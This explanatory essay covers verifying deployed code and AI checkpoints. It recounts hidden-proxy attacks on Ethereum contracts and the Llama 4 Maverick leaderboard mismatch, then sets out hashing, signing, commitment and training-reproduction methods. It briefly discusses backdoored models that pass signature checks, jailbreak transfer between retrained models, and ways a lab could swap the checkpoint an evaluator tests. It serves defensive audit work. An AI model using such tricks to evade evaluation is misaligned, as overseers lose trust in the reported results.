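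The number of proxies is a poor measure of their importance. In Zhang and colleagues' data, 83% of proxies had forwarded fewer than ten transactions, while the proxy for USDC, a large dollar-pegged token, accounted for 38% of all the transactions that proxies forwarded. Someone who checks contracts that hold a lot of money will probably encounter proxies often.

About 80% of the proxies had a function for changing the implementation. Over 98% of these had only ever used one implementation, but their owners can still change it. *The Dark Side of Upgrades* (2025) examined 37 security incidents connected with upgrades, involving a total of more than $400 million.

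To display the right source code for a proxy, a website has to find the address of the proxy's implementation. EIP-1967, an Ethereum standard, reserves a specific storage slot in the proxy for this address, and Etherscan and similar sites read it there. But a proxy can call a different address. When Zhang and colleagues replayed past transactions, they found 1,213 proxies that ran a different implementation from the one in the standard slot. They also found that Etherscan displayed the wrong implementation for such proxies, but they couldn't tell how many of the developers meant to deceive anyone.

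Etherscan warns in *Proxy Contracts* that the site does not automatically verify that the implementation code it displays is the code that runs, so malicious implementations could stay hidden. It also tells users to repeat the check after an upgrade, so the displayed implementation may be out of date.

### The hidden proxies of July 2025

On July 8, 2025, David Benchimol of the security company Venn alerted Dedaub to a suspicious pattern a colleague had noticed. Someone had taken over new proxies and left them working normally. Dedaub's *CPIMP Attack* reports that the two firms found tens of affected contracts across several blockchains, belonging to well-known projects such as EtherFi, Pendle and Origin.

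The attacker had exploited a gap in how developers set up proxies. Many deploy the proxy in one transaction and send its first instructions, which name its owner, in another. In between, anyone can send those instructions. Zhang and colleagues had already found that developers often leave this gap open, and identified one case that put over $2 million at risk. Developers would normally notice an intruder because their own setup transaction would fail, but this attacker's code let it succeed.

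The attacker then inserted an extra proxy between the original proxy and the legitimate implementation. The extra proxy passed most calls along unchanged, so the projects worked as their users expected. After each call, it also wrote its own address back into the original proxy, so an ordinary upgrade could not remove it.

Anyone who looked up one of these contracts on Etherscan saw the legitimate implementation. Etherscan read the implementation's address from the contract's storage rather than relying on the contract's own announcements, which are easy to fake. But different proxy standards store that address in different slots. The affected proxies followed EIP-1967, while the attacker had written the legitimate address into a slot used by an older standard, and Etherscan read the older slot.

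The extra layer was visible in the transaction traces, which list every call that one contract makes to another.

| | Ordinary proxy | Proxy with the hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| Delegated calls in the trace | One: proxy to implementation | Two: proxy to hidden layer, then hidden layer to implementation |
| Result of a normal transaction | As expected | As expected |
| Implementation on Etherscan | The legitimate one | The legitimate one |

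Rescuing one project from the hidden proxies could alert the attacker, who might then rob the others. So SEAL 911, an emergency group for cryptocurrency attacks, coordinated the work over about 36 hours and tried to make most of the rescues happen at the same time. Some hidden proxies blocked any transfer of more than about 90% of a contract's balance, and Pendle lost small amounts as a result. Etherscan marked the contracts the group had identified and said it would fix the bug.

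The scale of the attack is uncertain. Protos' *Just another day in DeFi* quotes Venn's announcement that the backdoor affected "thousands of smart contracts" and put over $10 million at risk. Dedaub counted only tens of contracts but thought at least tens of millions of dollars could have been affected. Dedaub's contract count probably deserves more weight, because Dedaub describes how its team searched for infected contracts and removed false positives.

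The rescue missed at least one victim, Kinto, which lost $1.55 million on July 10, two days after Venn's alert. According to Rekt's *USPD* (2025), an anonymous account of a later theft, the attacker had taken over one of Kinto's proxies in March, two seconds after it was deployed.

### The USPD theft

The developers of USPD, a cryptocurrency pegged to the US dollar, deployed it on September 16, 2025, two months after Dedaub and others had publicised the hidden proxies. They still deployed the proxy and set it up in two separate transactions. According to Rekt, the proxy appeared at 9:01:59, the attacker took control at 9:02:11, and the developers' setup transaction arrived 24 seconds later.

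For the next eleven weeks, USPD worked normally. The attacker's layer forwarded calls to the implementation that Nethermind and Resonance had audited, and Etherscan displayed the audited code. On December 4, the attacker used the stolen powers to replace the implementation and created about 98 million USPD, roughly ten times what the deposited collateral should have allowed. The attacker also took about 232 stETH, a token that represents staked ether. Halborn, a security company, puts the total loss at over $1 million.

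USPD's developers said that the theft was not due to a flaw in the contract's logic, which seems to be true. The auditors had reviewed the files in a repository that never contained the hidden proxy. Rekt quotes an auditor who says that audits often exclude deployment on the assumption that someone will deal with it later. A firm hired to compare the deployed system with the audited one, as MixBytes was for Lido, would have had a good chance of finding the proxy if it had looked beyond Etherscan's page.

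It isn't clear why Etherscan still displayed the wrong implementation after promising a fix in July. The fix may not have been ready, or the attacker may have found another way to mislead the site. Rekt says the attacker falsified the standard EIP-1967 slot, not the older one that Dedaub described, but this is hard to reconcile with how these proxies work. A proxy that takes its destination from the standard slot would bypass the hidden layer if that slot held the legitimate address. Rekt also reports that the two delegated calls were visible in USPD's transactions the whole time.

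### Rules for checking a contract

A verifier should compare every byte, or publish a list of anything it left out and how someone checked each item. Sourcify's records of permitted differences are a good start. For Saddle, the list would have included a library address, and readers would next have asked which code was at that address. The list also helps later readers, who may know about a trick that the verifier didn't.

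The verifier then has to follow every address that the code depends on. It has to read the proxy's current implementation from a node, compare that contract with its source code, and do the same for its libraries and anything they call. It should also record who can change each address. The search can't always be complete, because some contracts let the user choose which other contract to call, as *On-Chain Analysis of Smart Contract Dependency Risks on Ethereum* (2025) points out, but it is still far better than stopping at the first address. A router that passes requests to several AI models needs the same kind of search.

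A result also needs a date, or preferably a block number, and the verifier should repeat the check before anyone relies on it. Tornado Cash's voters needed a second comparison just before the proposal ran. For proxies, the verifier has to fetch the addresses and the code again rather than rely on upgrade announcements, because the code behind the hidden proxies could change without an announcement.

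When a label conflicts with an execution trace, the verifier should rely on the trace. Reading the standard slot directly would have exposed the July proxies, if Dedaub's account is right, but not the 1,213 that ignore that slot. A trace reveals both kinds because it lists the contracts that ran. Two delegated calls don't prove that something is wrong, since contracts also use delegated calls to reach their libraries. The verifier should look for an address it hasn't already checked.

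A trace is reliable only for the transaction it records. Dedaub found that the hidden proxies could treat particular functions or callers differently, so a verifier's own test might look clean while another user's transaction ran code at a different address. Zhang and colleagues advise users to simulate a transaction before sending it, which at least covers the call they are about to make. To vouch for the contract more generally, a verifier should examine traces from many users and functions and read the code at every address that appears in them.

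## Recording exactly which checkpoint was evaluated

Anyone who doubts a contract's label can fetch its bytecode again, because the nodes still store it. An AI evaluator may not be able to re-examine the model, because the provider can update or delete the evaluated copy after the test. A verifier who arrives a month later would then have only the evaluator's notes to compare with the running model, so those notes need to identify one particular checkpoint, which a name alone does not do.

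### Two models called Maverick

On April 5, 2025, Meta released the weights of its Llama 4 Maverick model for anyone to download. The announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The score came from what the announcement called an "experimental chat version", which was not the model people could download.

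The experimental version ranked second on the site. Testers soon noticed that Maverick performed differently elsewhere, so LMArena added the downloadable version, which ranked 32nd. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) gives both ranks and cautions that scores on the site are often very close, so a drop of 30 places may exaggerate the difference in quality. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena described the experimental version as "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and said that Meta should have made this clearer.

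Meta gave the two versions different names. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the company correctly labelled its entry Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, and that the site's rules did not specifically forbid customized models. The download was called Llama-4-Maverick-17B-128E-Instruct. But the names didn't show whether the weights differed or only the settings. Meta's head of generative AI attributed the uneven quality users saw to services that had not finished setting the model up, which may explain some of the complaints. If Meta had published a hash for each version, anyone could have seen whether the weight files were the same.

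Yann LeCun, then leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, later said that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. He had also said that he had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models by then, so his account may be second-hand. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) gives firmer evidence of how many candidates there were, with a count of 27 private Meta variants on the site in a single month before the release. It also reports that the site did not guarantee that a model on its leaderboard matched the one the public could use. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes with Meta, but the count comes from data they collected on the site.

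The site, now called Arena, has since tightened its rules. Its policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, requires a provider that wants a score listed for an early release to confirm in writing that the model is identical to the one it will release. Arena removes the model if it finds a difference. The policy doesn't ask for a hash, so the written promise is hard to check. Arena provides better protection by marking the early score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the model after its public release.

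### How developers and evaluators identify a model

Developers report their own tests in documents called system cards. According to Anthropic's 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the two have identical weights but different safeguards. Unless otherwise noted, the card's results come from the "final snapshots". Because the final version tended to refuse some of the biology tests, several of those scores come from an earlier snapshot without refusal training. The card identifies which kind of snapshot produced which results, but a verifier can't check a file against a phrase like "final snapshot".

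A month can also identify a version. On August 6, 2026, OpenAI put new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna into ChatGPT and left the earlier versions running in its coding tool, Codex, and in ChatGPT Work. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) calls the new ones the August versions and the earlier ones the July versions. It also compares them with the latest versions of older models, and warns that the older models' scores may differ slightly from those published at launch. Two published scores for one older model may therefore describe different checkpoints.

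External evaluators depend on what the developer gives them. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, reported on GPT-5.6 Sol in June. OpenAI had given it access to "the final checkpoint" and a "railfree" version, both through an API, which is an interface for sending requests to a model on someone else's servers. METR's list of what it received does not include a hash, and METR could not have computed one through the API. Six weeks later, two models called GPT-5.6 Sol were in use. METR's findings presumably apply to the July version, but readers have to infer this from the dates.

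### What belongs in the record

Several files in a checkpoint can change the model's answers. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guide from an industry group, the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends listing every file and its hash in a single manifest. If a developer signs each file separately, the files can get out of sync, and users have to collect and check many signatures.

| Item | What it does | Why the record needs it |
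|---|---|---|
| Weight files | Contain the numbers that training adjusted | They determine most of the model's behaviour |
| Tokenizer | Splits text into numbered pieces, called tokens | With another tokenizer, the same question reaches the model as different numbers |
| Configuration | Gives the model's dimensions and other settings | The same weights can compute something else under different settings |
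| Chat template | Marks where each speaker's turn starts and ends | It can add default instructions, and models respond differently to unfamiliar markings |
| Adapters | Add small sets of extra weights to the main ones | An adapter can change behaviour and leave the main files untouched |
| Numerical precision | Sets how many bits each number gets | Fewer bits mean more rounding |
| Bundled code | Loads or runs the model in a non-standard way | It can change anything, including the weights |

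If a checkpoint has no adapters or bundled code, the record should include an entry for their absence, because a missing entry might only mean that nobody checked. Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, propose that developers declare whether a checkpoint contains custom code. Some older file formats also allow code to be hidden among the weights and run when someone loads the model.

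The evaluator should record the numerical precision of both the stored weights and the calculation, even if the manifest covers every file. A server can read 16-bit weights from disk and round them to 8 bits in memory without changing the file hashes. System prompts and filters usually sit outside the checkpoint and need their own record.

### Hashing the files or the numbers

Llama-2-70B's weights take up 140 GB at two bytes each, and developers normally split weights of that size into several files. Suppose a provider receives the weights in fifteen files and combines them into five. The weights are unchanged, but none of the new files has a hash in the evaluator's record. Converting the weights to a new file format has the same effect. A verifier who compares only file hashes would wrongly report that the model had changed.

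The alternative is to hash the weights themselves, independently of the files. A model's weights are arranged in tensors, which are grids of numbers with names such as "layer 12, output". A verifier can hash them in a fixed order:

1. Sort the tensors by name.
2. For each tensor, write out its name, its dimensions and its number format, followed by its numbers in a fixed order.
3. Hash the whole sequence.

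The dimensions matter because a grid of two rows and three columns can contain the same bytes as one of three rows and two columns, but the model would compute something different with each. The evaluator also has to publish the hashing procedure, since a different sorting rule would produce a different hash.

A tensor hash still depends on how the numbers are stored. The numbers 1 and 2 are 3f80 and 4000 in a common 16-bit format, but 3f800000 and 40000000 in the standard 32-bit format. Because the bytes differ, the hash changes unless the procedure first converts everything to one format. Converting these 16-bit numbers to 32 bits loses no information, but quantization usually loses some. If the only available values are 0.03 and 0.04, a weight of 0.037 becomes 0.04, and nobody can recover the original from the rounded number.

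| Change to the checkpoint | Do the weights change? | File hashes | Tensor hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting the weights into different files | No | Change | Stays the same |
| Converting to a new file format | No | Change | Stays the same if the names, layout and number format do |
| Storing 16-bit numbers in 32 bits | No | Change | Changes, unless the procedure converts first |
| Renaming or joining tensors | No | Change | Changes |
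| Quantization | Yes | Change | Changes |
| Further training | Yes | Change | Changes |
| Editing the chat template | No | One changes | Stays the same |

File hashes are like Sourcify's exact match, which can fail just because a folder was renamed, and a tensor hash is more like its ordinary match. The comparison is imperfect because a Sourcify match ignores only details that don't affect the program, while a tensor hash ignores the tokenizer and chat template, which affect the model's answers. So an evaluator should record both the tensor hash and the hashes of all the files. If the weight files have changed but the tensor hash and the other files' hashes still match, the provider has probably just repackaged the model.

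If the tensor hash has changed as well, the provider needs to explain why. For a quantized model, it could publish the conversion program and its settings. Someone with access to the original weights could repeat the conversion and compare the results, much as a contract verifier recompiles source code. This works only if the conversion gives the same output every time. A match shows that the quantized model came from the original weights, but the evaluator's scores still describe the original model.

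### A Merkle tree for 140 GB of weights

With an ordinary hash of 140 GB of data, checking any part means reading all of it. A Merkle tree solves this by hashing small blocks separately and then hashing the hashes. CoSAI suggests hashing extremely large files in portions, partly because several processors can then share the work.

Suppose the verifier divides Llama-2-70B's weights into 4,096-byte blocks, each with room for 2,048 weights. Each block's hash is 32 bytes, so 128 hashes fit into a new block of the same size. The verifier hashes those new blocks too, and repeats this until only one block is left.

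| Level | Number of blocks | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 34,179,688 | The model's weights |
| 1 | 267,029 | Hashes of the weight blocks |
| 2 | 2,087 | Hashes of the level 1 blocks |
| 3 | 17 | Hashes of the level 2 blocks |
| 4 | 1 | Hashes of the level 3 blocks |

The hash of the last block is the root, which is 32 bytes long and depends on every weight in the model. The four levels of hashes take up about 1.1 GB, or 0.8% of the size of the weights. To check one block of weights against the root, a verifier needs to hash only that block and one block from each level above it, five blocks in total. A server can do the same for each block it reads from disk.

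The tree also lets an inspector check samples of a secret model without seeing the rest. The inspector picks blocks at random, and the provider supplies those blocks and the hashes that link them to the root. If 1% of the blocks are wrong, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one. Further training usually changes most blocks, so a small sample would expose it. But if someone has altered a single block, a sample of 300 has only about one chance in 114,000 of including it. Confirming that two checkpoints are identical requires computing the root from all the blocks. Reading the weights at two gigabytes per second would take 70 seconds, so an inspector with access to the machine has little reason to rely on samples.

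A tree built over the original files has the same weakness as the file hashes, because moving data from one file to another shifts the blocks. The verifier can avoid this by arranging the tensors in the fixed order and then dividing that sequence into blocks.

### Signing the record

If a website lists a hash next to a model, an intruder who replaces the model can replace the hash too. A digital signature makes this harder. The signer computes the signature from the data with a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. An intruder without the private key can't produce a valid signature for the replacement.

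In April 2025, Google announced the first stable version of a free library for signing models, which it had worked on with NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer as part of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). The library hashes a model's files, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest. The signature goes into a separate file, so signing doesn't alter the model. To verify the model, a user's software checks the signature, hashes the files again and compares the new hashes with those in the manifest.

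NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed every model it publishes in its online catalogue since March 2025, including a 131 GB version of Llama 3.1. The signature covers the weights, configuration and tokenizer together, so the check fails if a user receives the right weights with the wrong tokenizer.

If a private key leaks, a thief can sign anything in the owner's name. The OpenSSF library supports ordinary keys but also works with Sigstore, which lets developers sign with an existing online account and a short-lived certificate. Sigstore records signatures in a public log. A developer could still sign two models and send them to different people, but both signatures would appear in the log, and someone who looked could ask why there were two. It is therefore safer to say that the log leaves evidence than to say, as Google does, that it rules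 out giving different users different models under one signature scheme.

Matching hashes show that two sets of data are the same. A signature also shows that whoever controls a particular key or account vouched for the data. Neither shows that the signer was honest or which model a server is running. Google's assurances assume that nobody has compromised the computers that trained the model. CoSAI also worries that an insider could alter the weights between training and publication, before anyone signs them, so it recommends signing as soon as training ends and again at publication. A model with a hidden backdoor, which makes it misbehave only when given a rare trigger, can still have a valid signature because signing doesn't test behaviour.

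### Attaching a test result to a hash

The same tools can sign both a model and statements about it. CoSAI gives the general form of such a statement as "model X has property P, as attested by identity A", and includes a test score among its examples of a property. The OpenSSF library writes its manifests in a format called an in-toto statement, which identifies files by their hashes and can hold further claims about them. Because each statement refers to exact bytes, nobody can move it to another model with the same name. Tan and colleagues propose that developers include summaries of evaluations in these statements, but they have not yet measured how well the system works.

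A useful statement about an evaluation would contain:

- the tensor hash and the manifest of files
- the precision of the calculation, and any adapters
- the test's version, its settings and the prompts around each question
- the result, with the date
- the model name and web address through which the evaluator reached the model
- who computed the hash, and on which machine

If LMArena had published a statement like this with Maverick's score, anyone who downloaded the model could have computed its hash and seen that the score was for a different checkpoint, without needing to know what "experimental" meant.

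A developer's signature on a test score proves only that the developer reported the score. CoSAI allows other parties to add their own statements about a model, so an evaluator can sign its own findings and readers don't have to trust the developer's summary. CoSAI also says that a developer needs a new signature after quantizing a model or training it further. The old evaluation statement doesn't apply to the new model, because the new model has a different hash.

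### Recording a secret checkpoint

A lab that keeps its weights secret can publish a commitment. It computes the root R of the Merkle tree, chooses a random 32-byte value r so that outsiders can't confirm a guess, and publishes C, the hash of r and R together. Later, the lab can show r and the weights to an inspector, who recomputes R and C and compares C with the published value.

A commitment is useful for an evaluation only if the evaluator knows that it covers the tested model. Suppose a lab publishes a commitment to checkpoint A but connects the evaluator's API to checkpoint B, which is more cautious. The evaluator tests B and prints the commitment to A in its report. Years later, the lab can open the commitment honestly, and the inspector will find that it matches A. Every hash and signature will be valid even though the scores came from B. The same mismatch could happen by accident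 at a company with dozens of variants on its servers.

The evaluator can prevent this by computing the hash during the test, from the copy of the weights being tested. The easiest way is to run the model on the evaluator's own machines. If the lab won't let the weights leave its building, the evaluator can send someone to run the hashing program there and watch the model load from the same disk. The evaluator should bring its own copy of the program, since one supplied by the lab could print any hash the lab chose. The evaluator should also hash the weights again after the test, in case someone replaced them in between. Hardware that signs a report of what it loaded, as in the *Attestable Audits* proposal, could replace the person watching.

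An evaluator with only API access can't do any of this. It can still ask the lab for a commitment and publish it, labelled as the lab's own statement. It should also keep the exact requests, settings and answers, so that someone with access to the committed weights could rerun the requests and check whether the answers match.

Commitments take almost no effort to produce, so a lab with 27 variants could publish 27 commitments and decide after the tests which one to call the evaluated model. To prevent this, the lab should publish the commitment before testing starts, and the evaluator should sign a statement naming that commitment, whether the results are good or bad. When the lab releases the model, it should publish the same commitment again. If it chose a new random value, the commitment would be different even for identical weights, and outsiders couldn't connect the released model with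 the tested one.

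## Rebuilding a checkpoint from its training recipe

A hash identifies a checkpoint but doesn't show how its developer made it. A developer might promise that it kept a public test's questions out of the training data, or that nobody secretly fine-tuned the model (trained it a little further on extra data). Even a thorough evaluation could miss a breach of such a promise. To check provenance, a verifier has to connect the weights to the data and code that supposedly produced them. The most direct way is to retrain the model, which is the counterpart of recompiling a contract.

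### Reproducible builds

Programmers have spent more than a decade making builds of ordinary software repeatable. The Reproducible Builds project promotes this practice, and its *Definitions* calls a build reproducible if anyone with the same source code, build environment and instructions can recreate the same files bit for bit. The environment matters because a new compiler version may produce different output. The project's *What's in a build environment?* therefore recommends recording the tools and their versions and publishing the record with the program.

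Debian is a free operating system made up of tens of thousands of packages. Most users install packages that Debian has already compiled, so an intruder on the compiling machine could add malicious code that isn't in the source. In May 2026, *bits from the release team* (Gevers, 2026) announced that Debian "must ship reproducible packages". Debian now keeps new packages out of its next release if it can't reproduce them, with some exceptions. It's FOSS's *In a Big Move to Linux Security, Debian Makes Reproducible Builds Mandatory* reported that 98.29% of processor-independent packages already passed, while 414 failed. Failures usually have mundane causes, such as a timestamp inside the file.

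Debian's check uses the build environment recorded for each package, and it shows whether anyone can reproduce the files that people actually install. In a later message, Gevers acknowledged that some people call this the easy version, since the Reproducible Builds project also runs a stress test. A model verifier likewise aims only to rebuild one particular checkpoint under recorded conditions.

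Software rarely rebuilds identically unless someone has prepared it to. Reproducible Builds (2026) summarises a study in which Oreofe Solarin tried to build Docker images from the recipes in 2,000 software projects. Only 56% produced an image, and 2.7% of those images were identical when rebuilt. After Solarin changed the build settings, 78.7% still differed.

### Why a second training run gives different weights

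Training starts from random weights and improves them in many small steps. At each step, the computer runs the model on a batch of examples, calculates how each weight should change to reduce the error, and updates the weights. Most of this work happens on GPUs, processors that do thousands of calculations at once.

| Source of variation | What differs between runs | How to control it |
|---|---|---|
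| Random numbers | The starting weights and other random choices | Record the seed, the number that the computer generates the others from |
| Data order | Which examples share a batch, and which come first | Record the order |
| Parallel scheduling | Which part of a GPU finishes first | Fix the order in which the GPU combines the parts |
| Software | How compilers, libraries and drivers arrange a calculation | Keep a copy of every version |
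| Hardware | How each type of GPU adds and rounds | Use the same type, or imitate it |

Hatta (2026), in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, gives a similar list and points out that a seed may not be enough. In a run spread over many machines, the random numbers used in training can also depend on scheduling.

The order of additions matters because computers round their results. Many developers train models in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with eight significant binary digits. Between 256 and 512, it can represent only even numbers. The number 257 lies exactly halfway between 256 and 258, and the standard rule rounds a tie to the neighbour whose last binary digit is 0, which here is 256. Adding the same three numbers in a different order therefore gives a different total:

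| Order | First addition | Second addition |
|---|---|---|
| (256 + 1) + 1 | 256 + 1 = 257, rounded to 256 | 256 + 1 = 257, rounded to 256 |
| 256 + (1 + 1) | 1 + 1 = 2 | 256 + 2 = 258 |

GPUs often keep running totals in 32 bits, but the same problem then occurs at 16,777,216 instead of 256.

In *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core*, Yang, Deng and colleagues (2026) identify the order of additions as the main reason that two versions of a GPU calculation differ. A GPU splits a long sum into parts, and if it adds each part to the total as soon as that part is ready, the order depends on timing. Software can also change the order. Yang and colleagues warn that even a driver update can change the bits of the result, and that PyTorch, a popular training library, guarantees repeatable results only within one release on one platform.

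The type of GPU can also change the result of a calculation. In *Hawkeye*, Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026) added the same four products, with a true total of about 0.002, on two NVIDIA GPUs. The A100 returned 0.0020 and the L40S returned 0.

These differences grow because each training step starts from the weights that the previous step produced. If rounding changes one weight, the model's errors on the next batch change slightly, and so do the corrections to nearly all the other weights. A difference that grew by 1% per step would be about 21,000 times larger after 1,000 steps, and a large training run has many more steps than that.

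To test how much this matters, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, took a published model with about a billion weights and retrained it twice with the same code, data, seed and starting weights. They gave all the models the same safety training, then compared which of 3,212 jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) worked on each. The two new models agreed with the original, and with each other, barely more than models from different seeds did, even though both new models were trained on the same type of GPU. So a retrained model can't replace the original in a safety evaluation, even if the developer followed the recipe honestly.

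### Training runs that repeated exactly

Developers can avoid these differences by controlling every source of variation. Hatta reports that Chen and colleagues did this in 2022 for six open-source models and one commercial model. They recorded and replayed the random choices, and replaced the GPU operations that gave varying results.

A training run is easier to reproduce on the same type of GPU. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) reports that repeated runs gave identical results on one type but different models on different types. Its solution is to calculate with extra precision and then round, while the developer logs the rounding decisions for the auditor to follow. This removed all differences among three types of GPU for an image classifier and for fine-tuning the language model GPT-2. Badash and colleagues object that the log takes up a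 lot of storage. They instead worked out how several NVIDIA GPUs add and round, then reproduced large matrix multiplications bit for bit on an ordinary processor. This could settle a dispute over one calculation, but ordinary processors are much too slow to repeat a large training run.

Reinforcement learning is harder to repeat. The model writes answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely, so one different word can change everything that follows. The software that generates the answers processes requests in batches, and the batch size can change the order in which numbers are added. This can change how the results are rounded, and so which word the model writes. The company Thinking Machines Lab addressed this with batch-invariant kernels, small GPU programs that keep the same order whatever the batch size.

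LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes two reinforcement learning runs that used these kernels on Qwen3-8B, a model with about eight billion weights. The runs produced identical curves. Matching hashes of the final weights would have been stronger evidence, since a curve only summarises a run. Generating answers took 34% longer on average, and the method did not yet support mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. DeepSeek-V4 is a mixture-of-experts model. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* describes another demonstration, on a single machine, and adds that large runs usually work differently.

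*Full Determinism for Reproducible RL Training*, by Hu, Huang and colleagues, documents a similar feature of the training toolkit verl. The feature typically reduces training speed by 10% to 30%, and they advise against using it for production training. It also doesn't work when the model uses tools over several turns, because tools take varying amounts of time to reply and requests therefore reach the software in a different order each time. Hu and colleagues consider this unavoidable. It is a serious limitation for anyone who wants to check how a developer trained an AI agent. The developer could probably get around it by saving every answer and tool reply, so that a verifier could repeat the weight updates from the record. The verifier would still have to check that the model wrote the saved answers.

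The largest example is DeepSeek-V4. According to DeepSeek (2026), the Pro version has 1.6 trillion weights, uses 49 billion of them for each token, and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. DeepSeek built deterministic, batch-invariant kernels to make training repeatable and to get the same bits in training and in use. One stated purpose is debugging, since engineers can find the cause of a sudden problem more easily if they can reproduce it.

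Much of the work went into making additions happen in the same order every time. In one part of training, many units of a GPU used to add their results to a shared total as they finished. DeepSeek gave each unit its own total and now combines the totals in a fixed order. In another part, several GPUs wrote to the same memory in no set order, so DeepSeek set the order in advance and gave each GPU its own space. It also replaced NVIDIA's standard library for multiplying matrices.

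DeepSeek calls the overhead "minimal" but gives no overall figure. It reports that its matrix multiplication is at least as fast as a standard method in most major cases. Yang and colleagues cite an overhead of up to 20% for fixing the order in other systems, so DeepSeek's result is impressive if it holds across a whole run. DeepSeek describes the tools for repeating a run but does not report a second V4 run that matched the first.

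### Hatta's requirements and a frontier model

Hatta proposes seven requirements for a reproducible model build. They are meant for future self-improving systems, but Hatta thinks the first five could apply to existing and near-term models with enough work. The last column compares each requirement with the training of a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time.

| Requirement | What it asks for | For a frontier model |
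|---|---|---|
| 1. Complete inputs | The exact data, code, settings and starting weights | The developer could list them but would rarely publish the data |
| 2. Deterministic training | The same bits from the same inputs, or a stated tolerance | DeepSeek's tools suggest that this is feasible |
| 3. Fixed tools and hardware | Named versions and machines, or software that removes the differences | The verifier probably needs a similar cluster of GPUs |
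| 4. Outside testers | Independent organisations that rebuild models and publish hashes | They would need the secret data as well as the cluster |
| 5. A log of self-improvement | Every checkpoint, code change and dataset the system makes for itself | Possible if the developer starts early |
| 6. Lasting verifiability | Self-made changes that keep the system checkable | Nobody knows how; Hatta calls it a research target |
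| 7. Affordable checks | Small models first, and samples of a run for larger ones | Most verifiers can't afford a full second run |

Secret data is probably the biggest obstacle. A developer can commit to its training data by publishing a hash, but the verifier needs the data itself to retrain the model. Some of that data may contain personal information or copyrighted work that the developer can't legally share. A similar dataset would produce different weights. Hatta criticises the Open Source AI Definition for requiring only enough information about the data to build a "substantially equivalent" system.

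The inputs can also include other models. DeepSeek first trained separate specialist models in areas such as mathematics and coding, then trained V4 to imitate them. Someone rebuilding V4 from scratch would have to rebuild the specialist models too.

The hardware has to be similar because a different number of GPUs can split the sums differently. A verifier with half as many GPUs may not be able to make up for it by running them twice as long, unless the developer designed the calculation to allow it.

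Repeating V4-Pro's main training run would cost roughly $13 million. A common rule of thumb allows six arithmetic operations per active weight per token, which gives about 10²⁵ operations for the run. If each GPU manages 400 trillion operations per second, that is 6.7 million GPU-hours, at an assumed price of $2 an hour. With 2,000 GPUs, the run would take almost five months. A government could afford this for an important model, but a small auditing firm could not, and the cost would recur with every new model. The estimate leaves out the specialists and all the later training. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), which proposes ways to verify compliance with rules on large training runs, rejects full repetition partly because of the cost.

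### Repeating randomly chosen segments

A verifier can instead repeat small parts of a run. The developer has to prepare for this while it trains the model:

1. The developer divides the run into segments and saves a checkpoint at the start and end of each. It also records which data the segment used, and in what order.
2. It puts these records into a Merkle tree and publishes the root.
3. The verifier then chooses some segments at random.
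4. For each one, the developer supplies the two checkpoints and the data, and the verifier checks them against the root.
5. The verifier repeats the segment from its starting checkpoint and compares the result with the recorded end.

Results may still differ slightly even when the trainer is honest, but each segment starts from recorded weights, so the differences have little time to grow. The verifier can therefore set a tolerance for each segment that would be too tight for a whole run.

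*Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) describes an early version of this idea, in which checking more segments gives the verifier more assurance. *Proof-of-Learning* (2021) has the verifier check the segments where the weights changed most. Other researchers soon found ways to fake records that passed, since a developer who can predict which segments will be checked can make the false ones look ordinary. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) has the verifier check randomly chosen segments as well as suspicious-looking ones, and reports that the combined checks catch all the attacks known at the time. In *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024), the developer publishes its hashes before the verifier reveals a secret random choice.

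If a developer fabricated a share s of the segments and the verifier checks k of them at random, the chance that every checked segment is genuine is at most (1 − s)ᵏ. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) tested this on small neural networks. In the simulated cheat, the developer stopped training early and submitted the last real checkpoint as the start and end of every remaining segment. The verifier checked ten segments per run.

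| Share of the run fabricated | Most that should pass | Passed in the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 31–49% |
| 30% | 3% | 2–4% |
| 50% | 0.1% | None |

By this formula, checking 29 segments would give at least a 95% chance of catching a run that is 10% fabricated. Nguyen and colleagues also tampered with the weight updates or corrupted the training data throughout a run. Their system caught every case because the changes affected every segment.

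Verification took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as retraining, most of it for a reference run that the verifier trained to set the tolerance and perform a separate statistical check. That check added almost nothing to the system's accuracy, while repeating the ten segments took under 1.5 seconds. A verifier who skipped the statistical check could therefore avoid most of the computation, but would still need some honest segments of its own to set the tolerance.

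The networks had at most 500,000 weights, so the times are a poor guide to those for a frontier model. Storage would be a problem at that scale. One copy of V4-Pro's weights would take 3.2 TB at 16 bits per weight, and repeating a segment also requires other saved data. Nguyen and colleagues save space by choosing during the run which segments to check and deleting the data for the rest. However, a developer who knows how many segments the verifier will check can cheat freely once the last one has been chosen. They suggest giving every segment the same independent chance of selection, so that the developer never knows when the checks are over.

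### What the samples can miss

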